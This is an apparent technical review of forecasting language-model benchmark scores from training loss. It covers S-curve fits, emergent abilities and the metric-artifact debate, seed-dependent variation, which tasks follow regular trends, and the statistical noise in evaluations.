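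Task loss works better when models are trained on different data. *Loss-to-Loss Prediction* (2024) found accuracy difficult to predict from training loss, but in its plot of classification error against loss on the task itself, models trained on different collections of text fell roughly on a single line. Forecasters comparing data mixtures, or borrowing other developers' models for the second stage, therefore have good reason to use task loss despite the ladder's results.

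### Why small models cannot fix the top of the curve

Of the S-curve's parameters, height matters most for predicting a strong model's accuracy and is the hardest to estimate from weak models' results. For example, a forecaster might be choosing between two curves for a benchmark with b = 0.25 and k = 6. One has a = 0.75 and L₀ = 0.9 and rises to 100% accuracy. The other has a = 0.45 and L₀ = 0.985 and never rises above 70%.

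| Loss (bits per byte) | Curve with top at 100% | Curve with top at 70% | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 28.6% | 28.4% | 0.1 |
| 1.2 | 35.6% | 34.7% | 0.9 |
| 1.0 | 51.6% | 46.5% | 5.1 |
| 0.8 | 73.4% | 58.8% | 14.6 |
| 0.6 | 89.4% | 65.9% | 23.4 |

On a test with 1,000 questions, accuracies in this lower range have a standard error of about 1.5 points from chance alone. If the best small model has a loss of 1.2, a forecaster can hardly tell from its score which of the two curves is right, yet their forecasts for a model with a loss of 0.6 differ by 23 points.

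The algebra explains why. When the loss is well above the midpoint, e^(k(L − L₀)) is much larger than 1, and the formula becomes approximately

accuracy ≈ b + (a · e^(kL₀)) · e^(−kL)

The height and the midpoint now appear only as the product a · e^(kL₀), which is about 166 for both curves. A curve with a lower top and a midpoint at a higher loss can therefore have almost the same early rise. Testing more small models would give a more precise estimate of this product but would not separate the height from the midpoint. To separate them, the forecaster needs models with low enough loss that the curve has begun to bend towards its top.

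Forecasters without such models have to assume a maximum accuracy for the curve. Bhagia and colleagues added an invented data point to every fit, with a loss of 0 and an accuracy of 100%. This kept the fit from breaking down on noisy benchmarks, and every fitted curve had a maximum between 99% and 100%. Those maximums come mainly from the invented point, not from the ladder. Faulty questions can lower a benchmark's real ceiling, and the curve will then be too high for strong models. A maximum set too high can't explain the large ARC errors, though, because those forecasts were already too low and a lower maximum would have reduced them further.

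The alternative is to fit the curve to stronger models. Most of the small models in *Densing Law of LLMs* scored at chance level, so the researchers added well-trained open models from elsewhere, much as Meta had added Llama 2. None of Chen and colleagues' models up to 3 billion parameters did better than guessing on MMLU, so they used checkpoints of their 7B model instead and predicted the 13B model's score with a relative error of 3.5%. But the 13B model had used only about twice the compute of the 7B one, and a forecast is much less useful if it requires training a model with half the target's compute.

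Some researchers report the uncertainty instead of a single curve. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) refits the curves to many random resamples of the data and carries the spread through both stages to get a 95% interval for the predicted score. This interval reflects the scatter of the points, but it depends on the assumption that the curve is S-shaped. If no model in the data scores near the top of the curve, resampling cannot show whether that assumption holds there.

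Van Adrichem and colleagues instead make the benchmark easier, so that small models score higher. They give each model a hint, such as the first part of a worked solution, and vary how much of the solution it contains. In another version, a stronger model influences the choice of each token. They then fit one S-curve to accuracy as a function of both compute and the amount of help, with the curve's maximum as a free parameter, and use its value at zero help as the forecast. This method forecasts accuracy directly, without using loss, but it addresses the same shortage of high scores.

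A forecast based on Delphi models with at most 10²⁰ FLOPs, using hints from a stronger model, came within 3 points of the 25.9% that a model with 1,000 times the compute scored on the mathematics benchmark GSM8K. An ordinary curve fitted to the same small models was 13 points too low. Across several model families and three benchmarks, hints reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3. The method assumes that the maximum accuracy on a benchmark is the same with and without hints. The GSM8K result barely tests this assumption, because a model that answers a quarter of the questions correctly is still far from the maximum.

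## Why scores can jump while loss falls smoothly

Forecasters can fit a loss-to-accuracy curve only if some of their small models score above chance. On some tests, models score at chance or zero over a wide range of compute, and then somewhat larger models do well. Researchers call this emergence. Loss falls smoothly over the same range, so a forecaster could predict the next model's loss exactly and still miss a new ability. Researchers disagree about whether these jumps reflect sudden changes in the models or come from the way the tests are scored.

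### Abilities that small models lacked

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones lack it, and lists dozens of examples. On a test of simple arithmetic, such as adding three-digit numbers, GPT-3 models' scores stayed close to zero until training compute reached about 2 × 10²² FLOPs, then rose sharply. Scores for LaMDA, a family of Google models, rose similarly at about 10²³ FLOPs. On MMLU, models from three families did no better than guessing at 10²² FLOPs or less, but did clearly better at 3 to 5 × 10²³ FLOPs.

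The Word in Context benchmark tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 and Chinchilla scored at chance level even at their largest sizes, and GPT-3's developers suspected that its architecture or training objective was the cause. Then Google's PaLM, which had a similar design but used about five times the compute of the largest earlier models, scored above chance. Extrapolating from the earlier scores would have predicted no progress.

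Wei and colleagues already suspected that scoring was part of the explanation. For six emergent tasks, they also measured the loss on the correct answers and found that it fell even among small models whose scores were flat. But they could not tell from the falling loss at what scale the scores would start to rise.

### How all-or-nothing scoring creates a jump

A year later, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the choice of metric produces most of these jumps. Suppose an answer has n tokens and a model gets credit only if all of them are right. If the model gives each correct token a probability p, given the correct tokens before it, and L is its loss per answer token, then

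score = pⁿ = e^(−nL)

The table shows the result for an answer of ten tokens.

| Probability of each correct token | Loss per answer token (nats) | Expected correct tokens out of 10 | Whole answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.693 | 5.0 | 0.1% |
| 0.70 | 0.357 | 7.0 | 2.8% |
| 0.80 | 0.223 | 8.0 | 10.7% |
| 0.90 | 0.105 | 9.0 | 34.9% |
| 0.95 | 0.051 | 9.5 | 59.9% |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 9.9 | 90.4% |

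If an answer has ten tokens and all must be correct, raising the probability p of getting each token right from 0.5 to 0.9 increases the expected number of correct tokens by 80%, but raises the score from 0.1% to 35%. With longer answers, the score rises later and more steeply.

A sharp rise of this kind is still predictable, because the formula is continuous and anyone who can forecast the answer loss can calculate the score. But the calculation magnifies errors in the forecast. If the forecast loss is too low by 0.02 nats per token, the predicted score for a ten-token answer is 22% too high, a factor of e^0.2. If the true score is 35%, the prediction is almost 8 points too high. For a 100-token answer, the same error in loss makes the predicted score more than seven times the true score. On this account, all of the error comes from the loss forecast, because the formula for converting loss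 to score is known exactly.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo tested the idea on GPT-3 models with two arithmetic tasks. When answers had four or five digits, exact-match scores jumped as the models got larger. When the researchers scored the same outputs by how many tokens would have to change to correct the answer, performance improved smoothly with size. They also produced a jump in small image models. These models reconstructed pictures with steadily falling error, but seemed to gain the ability suddenly when the researchers counted only pictures whose error was below a cutoff.

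They then turned to BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, and found that over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under one of two metrics, exact match or multiple-choice accuracy. This share is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the tasks use those metrics. They also showed that jumps in LaMDA's multiple-choice accuracy disappeared under the Brier score. The paper explicitly leaves open the possibility that some abilities really do emerge.

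### Too few questions to see progress

All-or-nothing scoring would matter less if researchers could measure very low success rates. On a test with 100 questions, a model with a true success rate of 0.1% has a 90% chance of getting none right. Even with 1,000 questions, the chance is 37%. A tenfold improvement from 0.01% to 0.1% can therefore leave the measured score at zero. When Schaeffer and colleagues generated more arithmetic questions, every GPT-3 model scored above chance, and accuracy rose smoothly with model size.

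In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) increased the number of attempts per question instead of the number of questions. They objected that a smoother metric does not help forecast the original score. In their method, PassUntil, a model keeps answering a question until it has succeeded r times, where r is fixed and usually one or two. If that takes K attempts, the estimated success rate is r/K. With up to 100,000 attempts per question, they could measure success rates of about 0.001%.

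They trained two series of models with 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters, one on code alone and the other on code and general text. On several tasks, the success rate P followed

−ln P = c / N^α

where N is the number of parameters and c and α are constants for the task. They fitted the formula to models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and predicted the success rate of the largest one, first from the average over all questions and then from separate fits for each question. Emoji Movie, a test of guessing film titles from emojis, is a standard example of emergence.

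| Test | True success rate | Forecast from the average | Forecast from separate questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming), code series | 5.99% | 6.55% | 5.99% |
| HumanEval, mixed series | 4.28% | 5.19% | 4.40% |
| Date Understanding, mixed series | 0.346% | 0.377% | 0.352% |
| Emoji Movie, mixed series | 0.261% | 0.238% | 0.311% |

The paper highlights the best of these forecasts, which had a relative error of 0.05%, but the other three question-by-question forecasts were off by 2% to 19%. Forecasts from the average were off by 9% to 21%. The extrapolation was also short, because the largest model had only about 2.6 times the compute of the next largest. Still, a conventional test would have shown almost nothing on the last two tasks, so these forecasts would have been impossible without the finer measurement.

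Fitting questions separately makes sense because the formula e^(−nL) does not work when L is averaged across questions. Suppose a model gives each correct token a probability of 0.99 on half of the questions and 0.5 on the other half. Its average loss is 0.352 nats per token, and with ten-token answers it scores 45%. A model with that same loss on every question would score 3%. A forecaster who knows only the average loss on the answers can therefore be badly wrong even if the metric argument is correct.

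PassUntil did not make every task predictable. On five of eight tasks that require learning an unusual pattern from examples in the prompt, progress sped up as models grew, so the formula fitted to small models would have underestimated larger ones. Hu and colleagues fitted curves to this faster progress only after the fact. On the other three tasks, the smallest models failed all 100,000 attempts.

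The researchers proved that if a task has many reasoning steps that must all succeed, and each step follows the formula, progress on the whole task slows down rather than accelerating. In that case, −ln P for the whole task is a sum with one term per step. The terms for the easy steps shrink quickly, and after that the rate of improvement depends mainly on the hardest step. To explain the acceleration, they suggest that a model may contain two mechanisms for the same task, and that the one that works better at small scale improves more slowly. A curve with two mechanisms fit the data better, but this is weak evidence because it also had twice as many constants to adjust. If the explanation is right, the trend in small models reflects a mechanism that large models no longer rely on.

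PassUntil also works only where guessing scores zero. On a four-option test, random successes at a rate of 25% would hide any small improvement.

### A threshold in loss

The main evidence against the metric explanation comes from multiple-choice tests. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, for 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens each. They tested checkpoints on twelve benchmarks and plotted the scores against pretraining loss. On each benchmark, the scores of all three models followed the same curve.

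On eight benchmarks, scores improved from the start as loss fell. On MMLU, its Chinese counterpart C-Eval, GSM8K and a Chinese translation of GSM8K, scores stayed at the level of guessing until the loss reached about 2.2 nats, then began to rise. The researchers also trained 28 smaller models, with up to 6 billion parameters and 500 billion tokens. None scored clearly above guessing on these four tests, so a model ladder built from them would have shown no trend on those tests.

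Du and colleagues then replaced accuracy on MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous metrics, the probability of the correct choice and the Brier score, where lower is better. The probability stayed flat until the loss reached the same threshold. The Brier score improved earlier, but it did not fall below 0.75 until the loss reached the threshold. On a four-option test, a model that gives every option 25% scores 0.75, while one that always chooses A with full confidence averages 1.5. Both scores are possible without any knowledge of the questions, so the Brier score can fall by half simply because a model becomes less confident in its guesses.

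They make the same objection to the earlier LaMDA result. They estimate that only the largest LaMDA model beat guessing on the Brier score, so the score's smooth improvement did not show that the smaller models had any of the ability. This estimate depends on their assumption about how the published scores were scaled.

Small models struggle to answer with letters, which could explain part of the MMLU threshold. But scores improved from the start on RACE, a reading test that Du and colleagues presented in a similar format. They attribute the difference to MMLU being harder, because it requires specialist knowledge while RACE supplies a text containing the answer.

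The evidence is weaker for mathematics. Du and colleagues tried continuous metrics only on the two exam benchmarks, so the threshold on GSM8K might come from exact-match scoring on just 1,319 questions. Pythia models are too weak to register on GSM8K in ordinary tests, but researchers could measure and extrapolate their success rates by sampling many answers.

Even on MMLU, a flat line in a plot does not prove a true threshold exists. With about 14,000 questions, a score near 25% has a standard error of about 0.4 points, so the test cannot distinguish a model that knows nothing from one at the low end of an S-curve. Either way, a forecaster has no trend to extrapolate.

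### Runs that differ only in their random seed

In all of these accounts, scale and training recipe determine a model's score. Developers usually train only one model of each size, so they cannot check this assumption. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained many models that differed only in the random seed, the number that determines a model's starting parameters and the order of its training data.

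In one experiment, researchers used different random seeds to train 200 small models at each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the models split into one group that had learned a general method and another that mostly failed. As size increased, the share of successful models and the average accuracy both rose gradually, but the most common result switched abruptly from failure to success. A researcher who trained only one model per size would probably have seen a jump in scores, although with some seeds the scores rose steadily.

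The models still formed two groups when scored by the highest loss on any token in the answer, a continuous measure, so exact-match scoring did not cause the split. No model with fewer than three layers learned to add longer numbers reliably, but models had to be well above that minimum size before most of them succeeded.

The researchers could not afford to train large language models hundreds of times, so they took Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, randomized part of the final layers and continued training on news text mixed with MMLU-style questions. They did this 80 times for each mixture. When 5% of the data was questions, most of the smaller models scored near zero. At 10%, some still scored near zero and others scored 25% or more. Above 20%, all 80 smaller models scored around chance or better. The larger model did so consistently when only 10% of the data was questions.

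In the 10% case, the loss on the MMLU answers also formed two groups (p < 0.001), whereas ordinary training loss formed a single smooth distribution. Two runs could therefore have nearly the same training loss and very different scores. But this experiment provides little evidence about knowledge, because the failed models could not produce a valid answer choice and many of the successful ones were still roughly guessing. It shows that learning an answer format can depend on the seed when a damaged model has barely enough training data to relearn it.

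In a grammar experiment, Zhao and colleagues found score differences that were closer to differences in ability. They trained models from scratch to turn statements into questions, using examples that fit both the correct English rule and a simpler wrong one. Of 80 six-layer models trained on the same data, most applied the correct rule to new sentences and scored 100%, while some applied the wrong rule and scored 0%. The scores of three-layer models formed a single cluster around 70%.

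*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found similar randomness in ordinary pretraining. The study used Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds per size. One task was to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. All twenty models with 160 million or 410 million parameters learned it, but some of the smaller ones never did. When a model learned the task varied from seed to seed, but larger models learned it earlier on average.

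In each run, the probability of the correct token stayed very small, then jumped between two neighboring checkpoints. Probability is continuous, so a threshold in the metric cannot explain the jump. The researchers traced it to attention heads, the components that let a model use information from earlier tokens. They copied the attention patterns of 16 heads from the checkpoint after the jump into the one before it, which alone recovered most of the improvement. Their main tests used a single prompt per task, so they show how one narrow skill appears. A benchmark that combines many skills would rise more gradually.

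### Many small jumps in one average

Benchmark scores can jump while the average loss falls smoothly because, as Wang and colleagues found, the average combines abrupt drops on many tokens at different times. Suppose a new skill lowers the loss by 3 nats on 1,000 tokens in a validation set of a million. The average loss falls by only 0.003 nats, too little to notice on a loss curve. At the same time, the score on a benchmark made up entirely of questions that require the skill could go from 0% to 90%.

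Others have found hidden changes by splitting up the loss in different ways. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, grouped pieces of text whose loss changed similarly during training, and found groups that corresponded to recognizable skills. *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026) compares the probabilities a model gives to a grammatical sentence and an ungrammatical variant. Different points of grammar improved at different checkpoints while training loss fell smoothly. The gap in log-probability between the two sentences mostly widened as accuracy rose, so these improvements were not just an effect of counting answers as right or wrong.

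The seed studies and the token study seem to disagree about timing. Wang and colleagues found that the loss on a given token dropped at about the same time in runs with different seeds, whereas Baherwani and colleagues found that the timing of a skill varied. These findings may be compatible, because the token study compared representative tokens from three runs and did not report how often their timing differed. It also used ordinary text and a 1.5-billion-parameter model, while the seed studies concentrated on small models and on skills that those models could barely learn. If that difference explains the results, chance matters most for abilities that a model of a given size can barely learn, which are the ones a forecaster of emergence wants to predict.

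### Which jumps a forecaster can predict

A forecaster can anticipate a jump caused by all-or-nothing scoring by measuring the loss on the correct answers, or by sampling enough attempts to detect rare successes. Both methods work best for written answers, such as code and arithmetic, where guessing scores zero and even weak models sometimes succeed.

Once some model has crossed a loss threshold, a forecaster can estimate how much compute another model needs to reach the same loss. With the 2024 constants of the Hoffmann formula, even a 0.05-nat error in the threshold changes that estimate by a factor of about two at training compute between 1.2 × 10²¹ and 1.2 × 10²² FLOPs, and by more at larger scales. The value of 2.2 nats also applies only to the text and tokenizer that Du and colleagues used. For an ability that no model has yet shown, the forecaster has no threshold to use.

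When a model's score depends on the random seed, the best forecast gives the probability of each score. Suppose the model learns a skill in 60% of training runs and scores 90%, and scores zero in the rest. A forecaster might correctly predict the average score of 54%, but a developer who trains one model will get either 90% or 0%, so the forecast will miss by 36 or 54 points. If successful and failed runs have the same pretraining loss, knowing that loss exactly would not reduce the error, because all of it comes from the step from loss to score.

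Measurements inside the model can reduce the uncertainty once training is under way. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, trained 30 small models that differed only in their seeds. Each model learned to continue repeated sequences between steps 5,650 and 7,400. This skill requires an attention head that looks at the previous token. The head formed a median of 975 steps before the skill appeared, and the timing of its formation predicted almost perfectly the order in which the models would learn the skill. A rule based on training loss ranked the models equally well but gave only 50 steps of warning, when the jump was already beginning.

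Howe's rule, with all its settings fixed in advance, predicted the time of the jump to within 150 steps in 19 of 20 new runs across two new configurations. But halving the learning rate more than doubled the warning time, so a rule calibrated on one training recipe can fail on another. In an artificial language where the same attention head was useful for other reasons, the rule also gave a false alarm in all ten runs that could not learn the skill. Combining it with an early sign of the skill itself removed the false alarms. The method requires knowing which internal component an ability depends on, and researchers know this for very few abilities.

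A forecaster also has to decide which kind of jump to expect. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) points out that no theory yet predicts which tasks a model will master just by getting larger and which require a qualitative change in its internal structure. When every small model scores at chance on a task, a forecaster can't tell from those scores alone which kind of task it is.

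## How many tasks follow a regular curve

Benchmark scores can depart from a smooth curve in ways other than emergence. On some tasks accuracy falls as models improve, and on others it alternately rises and falls or scatters too widely to show a trend. If such tasks are common, forecasters can't treat them as exceptions, and a curve that worked on one benchmark is a poor guide to scores on another.

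### Past gains and the next gain

*Is AI Progress Impossible To Predict?*, a 2022 post on the forum LessWrong, made an early check on this without using loss. It compared successive gains on the same tasks. Across tasks, PaLM's gain from 8 to 62 billion parameters explained only about 4% of the variation in its gain from 62 to 540 billion. Similar comparisons with Gopher and Chinchilla showed no correlation.

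Several commenters attributed the near-zero correlation between successive gains to noise. If a task has the same true gain s at both steps, and its three measured scores contain independent errors e₁, e₂ and e₃, the measured gains are s + e₂ − e₁ and s + e₃ − e₂. An unluckily low score for the middle model therefore makes the first gain look too small and the second too large. Across tasks, the covariance of the two gains is Var(s) − Var(e), which is near zero when true gains vary between tasks about as much as scores vary by chance. The author thought it unlikely that the two variances would cancel in every comparison. One commenter concluded instead that a correlation near zero, rather than below it, implies some real persistence in the gains.

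Perfectly regular S-curves could also produce this result. A task near the bottom of its curve has a small gain followed by a large one, while a task near the top has a large gain followed by a small one. The post is good evidence against extending the last gain in a straight line, but weak evidence against fitting a curve through many models.

### Accurate averages and inaccurate single tasks

Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, had many more models to work with. They trained 104, with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters, on three collections of text, and tested them on 46 tasks. For their main forecasts they averaged the error rate, the share of wrong answers, over the 17 tasks on which at least one model with 154 million parameters beat chance by 10 points. They related this average to the loss L on C4 by

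error rate = ε − k · e^(−γL)

For models trained on C4, the fitted constants were ε = 0.850, k = 2.08 and γ = 0.756. The formula then gives an average error rate of 63.5% at a loss of 3.0 nats and 53.6% at 2.5.

The researchers combined this curve with a scaling law for loss to forecast the results of three 6.9-billion-parameter models, using about a twentieth of each model's compute. The table shows the relative errors in the predicted error rates.

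| Training text | ARC-Easy | LAMBADA | OpenBookQA | HellaSwag | Average of 17 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 29.0% | 15.0% | 16.8% | 79.6% | 0.14% |
| RedPajama | 5.2% | 14.4% | 8.4% | 25.7% | 0.05% |
| RefinedWeb | 26.1% | 16.6% | 1.9% | 82.0% | 2.94% |

The forecasts of the average across tasks were very accurate, but some forecasts for single tasks were too inaccurate to be useful. If a model's true error rate were 30%, a relative error of 80% would mean a forecast of 54% or 6%.

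The 0.05% error was partly luck. The second curve had three constants fitted to only six models, and leaving out the largest model raised the error to 10.64%. Single-task forecasts were even less stable. For the model trained on C4, the same omission cut the error on ARC-Easy from 29% to 0.9% but raised the error on OpenBookQA from 17% to 96%.

### Eighteen tasks out of 46

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reanalyzed these results by plotting accuracy against loss for each task. They judged that 18 of the 46 tasks, or 39%, improved smoothly and predictably. They sorted the other 28 into five classes.

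On a predictable task, accuracy rises as loss falls and stays close to the fitted curve. ARC-Easy behaves this way in Gadre and colleagues' plots. On an inverse task, accuracy falls as loss falls. *Task-Specific Efficiency Analysis* (2026) reports a mild example from newer models, though it compares them by size rather than loss. On IMDB film reviews, the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model scored 91.7% and the 72-billion-parameter model scored 88.6%.

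Nonmonotonic tasks switch between rising and falling, as CommonsenseQA did in this data. Noisy tasks improve overall, but with wide scatter around the trend. A very small test can look noisy because of sampling error alone. Novel Concepts, one of the BIG-Bench tasks in the set, has 32 questions, so a score near 50% has a standard error of about 9 points.

Scores on a trendless task are flat or too noisy to show a direction. Scores on MathQA, a set of mathematical word problems, stayed around chance. In the last class, breakthrough tasks, scores start flat, rise abruptly and then level off. Gadre and colleagues had already noticed that scores on a BIG-Bench task on computer-science algorithms followed a step-like curve.

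Some of these patterns can still be forecast. A steady decline is as easy to extrapolate as a steady rise, at least until it reverses. Breakthrough curves are S-shaped, and Lourie and colleagues wrote in an earlier version of the paper that these tasks are better fitted by a sigmoid, which many forecasters already use. But as with any emergent ability, it is hard to predict where the rise will begin. The 39% therefore covers only the tasks that fit one simple family of curves, and the share that fits some curve is probably higher.

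### The same task in two studies

A task's class can also change from one study to another. Lourie and colleagues compared Gadre and colleagues' results with those from DataDecide, a 2025 study of training datasets by Magnusson and colleagues. The two studies share ten tasks and some training text. To plot both studies on the same horizontal axis, Lourie and colleagues measured the C4 loss of 200 DataDecide checkpoints from models with 20 million to 1 billion parameters.

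Three tasks showed clearly different trends between the two studies. MMLU scores rose in both, but the shape of the rise and the amount of scatter differed greatly. CommonsenseQA scores were nonmonotonic in Gadre and colleagues' data but followed a clean curve in DataDecide. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about a passage, had a visible trend in Gadre and colleagues' data but none in DataDecide.

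The DataDecide models covered too narrow a range of losses for the trend to show on BoolQ, while Gadre and colleagues' models covered a wider one. For the other two tasks, the researchers note that the studies used different model architectures, prompts, numbers of worked examples and answer formats. Gadre and colleagues' version of CommonsenseQA also had fewer answer options, which changes the chance level. Any of these differences could matter, especially the answer format, but because the studies differ in all of them at once, we can't tell from comparing them which one changed the trend. The choice of validation text also matters, since it can reverse which training collection appears to give better scores at the same loss.

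### How much weight the 39% can bear

Lourie and colleagues assigned the classes by eye. They deliberately kept the definitions informal, arguing that researchers who disagree about examples would also disagree about formal criteria. They fit a curve to every task and reported how closely it matched, but they did not hold out the larger models and predict their performance. A task with some scatter might still allow a forecast within 3 points, and a close fit can still produce an inaccurate forecast, as happened with the model ladder on ARC-Challenge.

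The number of tasks is also small. If the 46 were a random sample of benchmarks, the 95% interval around 39% would run from roughly 25% to 53%. Some tasks overlap, since HellaSwag and MMLU each appear twice with different numbers of worked examples. Fifteen tasks have fewer than 300 questions, so some of the "noisy" and "trendless" results may come from measurement error rather than from the models.

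The size of the models is a more serious limit. Of the 104 models, 95 had at most 411 million parameters, and none used more than about 8 × 10²¹ FLOPs in training. At that scale, the models in Wei and colleagues' survey still scored around chance on MMLU. On 29 of the 46 tasks, no model with 154 million parameters got 10 points above chance. Many of the tasks were too hard for most of the models, but difficulty does not explain every irregular curve, since CommonsenseQA is among the 17 easier tasks and was still irregular.

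The models covered a wide range of losses, but few had the low losses that matter most. Gadre and colleagues' formula for models trained on C4 predicts that loss falls from about 5.2 nats for the smallest model to 2.3 for the largest, with the best 411-million-parameter model reaching about 2.8. Only three of the 34 models trained on C4 had more than 411 million parameters, so the evidence for any rise in score that begins below 2.8 comes from those three.

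### Replies and later evidence

*Small-Scale Experiments*, the 2026 paper by Lourie and different co-authors, repeats the 39% figure and suggests a cause. Small models are very sensitive to hyperparameters, the settings, such as learning rate, that developers choose before training. When the researchers tried only 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each model size, even the scaling law for loss did not show up, and it became accurate only with 256. According to the paper, these tuning problems also affect forecasts of benchmark scores, which have further problems of their own.

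Bad tuning explains irregular forecasts from compute better than it explains the 39%. If models trained on the same data share a single loss-to-accuracy curve, as they did in the same paper's experiments, bad tuning moves a model along that curve rather than off it. This could leave gaps in the curve, but it should not make accuracy rise and fall.

Nobody seems to have repeated the classification on much larger models. Krajewski and colleagues dispute the general pessimism because they found regular trends on several popular benchmarks with models of up to 17 billion parameters. However, they did not count how many tasks in a broad collection follow such trends.

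*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a later count, but it measured errors instead of sorting tasks into classes. It fitted an S-curve for each of 66 tasks to DataDecide models, then used the curves to predict the accuracy of models from other training runs, including some with up to 12 billion parameters, from their true losses. The predictions missed by 3.56 points on average. The table compares some of these errors with those from always guessing a task's average accuracy in the fitting data.

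| Task | Error of the S-curve (points) | Error of a constant guess (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Winogrande | 1.7 | 3.5 |
| HellaSwag | 4.0 | 6.6 |
| ARC-Easy | 5.0 | 7.9 |
| MMLU | 3.6 | 3.9 |
| BoolQ | 6.5 | 7.0 |

Knowing the loss reduced the error by between a third and a half on the first three tasks, but by less than a tenth on MMLU and BoolQ. The 3.6-point error on MMLU therefore looks small mainly because the scores varied little. Part of the error comes from differences in training data, and the error was about four times as large on other developers' models as on new runs of familiar ones. The result still supports the 2025 study's main point that the usefulness of a loss-to-accuracy curve varies greatly from task to task.

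### Why averages are easier to predict

Suppose the forecast for each task has an independent error with a standard deviation of 8 points. The average of n such forecasts has a standard deviation of 8/√n, which is 1.9 points for 17 tasks and 1.2 for 46. Errors that all tasks share do not cancel. If a shared error with a standard deviation of 2 points is added, the result for 17 tasks is

√(2² + 8²/17) ≈ 2.8 points

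and no number of additional tasks can bring it below 2.

Averaging also smooths the curve, as it does for loss. If 20 tasks each jump from 0% to 80% at a different loss, their average climbs in steps of only 4 points, and a smooth curve fits it well. Gadre and colleagues benefited from this because they fitted their curve directly to the average. They could also predict the average over all 46 tasks, including those near chance, to within 3%. The error rose sharply only when they narrowed the average to the few tasks on which small models did best.

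The average is enough for some decisions, such as choosing between training recipes. Gadre and colleagues ranked nine of their larger models by predicted average error, and the ranking had a correlation of 0.88 with the true one. But two models can both average 50% when one scores 50% on every task and the other scores 90% on half the tasks and 10% on the rest. A forecaster therefore learns little from the average about when models will be able to do one particular thing, such as write working code. If a single task went from 0% to 85%, the average of 17 tasks would rise by 5 points and the average of 46 by only 1.8, which is within the error of many forecasts.

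*Unveiling Downstream Performance Scaling of LLMs* (2025) observes that questions within one benchmark differ too much in difficulty for one curve to fit them all, so it fits curves to groups of questions. The researchers had small models answer each question 100 times, then grouped questions whose success rates changed in similar ways. A group still averages out some of the noise in individual questions, and its questions are more likely to share a curve than those in the whole benchmark. Because the grouping relies on the small models' success rates, it can't separate questions that all the small models fail.

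## Random variation in benchmark scores

If a developer trained the same model again with a different random seed, or stopped training a thousand steps earlier, its benchmark score would be a little different. Nobody can predict these differences, so even a forecaster with the right loss-to-accuracy curve would still be slightly off. The variation comes from the test's limited number of questions, the random starting values of the model's parameters, the order of the training data, and the checkpoint at which training stops.

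### The number of questions

Suppose a model has a probability p of answering a randomly chosen question correctly. Its score on the question is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, which has a variance of p(1 − p). For n independent questions the variances add up to n · p(1 − p). Dividing the total score by n to get the accuracy divides the variance by n², so the standard error of the accuracy is

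√(p(1 − p)/n)

At 50% accuracy, the standard error is 2.2 points for a test with 500 questions, such as OpenBookQA, and 0.4 points for one with 14,000, such as MMLU. About 95% of results fall within 1.96 standard errors of the expected score, or 4.4 and 0.8 points. Halving the standard error takes four times as many questions.

The formula understates the standard error when questions are related. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the example of DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. A model that misunderstands a passage tends to get several questions wrong at once. Allowing for this made the standard error 3.05 times as large, so the test is about as precise as one with 1,000 independent questions. For MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages, the factor was 1.88.

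The usual 95% interval is also too narrow for small tests. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) found in simulations that the interval contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time with 100 questions. If a model gets all 20 questions on a test wrong, the usual formula gives a margin of error of zero, while the Wilson interval, one of the alternatives the paper recommends, runs from 0% to 16%.

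Not all of this error matters to a forecaster, who usually tests the small models and the target on the same questions. If the test happens to contain easy questions, every model scores higher, and the fitted curve absorbs much of the effect. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, therefore separates data noise, which comes from the choice of questions, from prediction noise, which comes from variation in a model's answers to the same questions. If pᵢ is the probability of a correct answer to question i, then

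p(1 − p) = variance of pᵢ across questions + average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)

The first term on the right is data noise and the second is prediction noise. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of answering each question correctly on half of a 500-question test and a 10% chance on the other half. The full standard error is still 2.2 points, but if the model answered the same 500 questions again, its score would vary with a standard deviation of only 1.3 points. Data noise matters in full when the forecast is about a general ability rather than a score on one particular test.

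### Seeds, data order and checkpoints

In *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained ten models with 7 billion parameters on the same 210 billion tokens in the same order, changing only the starting parameters. The table compares the variation between these models' scores with the sampling error, which is the paper's reported 95% margin divided by 1.96.

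| Benchmark | Questions | Average accuracy | Sampling error (points) | Standard deviation across seeds (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COPA (cause and effect) | 100 | 78.8% | 4.2 | 2.2 |
| HumanEval | 164 | 11.9% | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| ARC-Challenge | 1,165 | 39.7% | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| HellaSwag | 10,042 | 70.1% | 0.5 | 0.2 |
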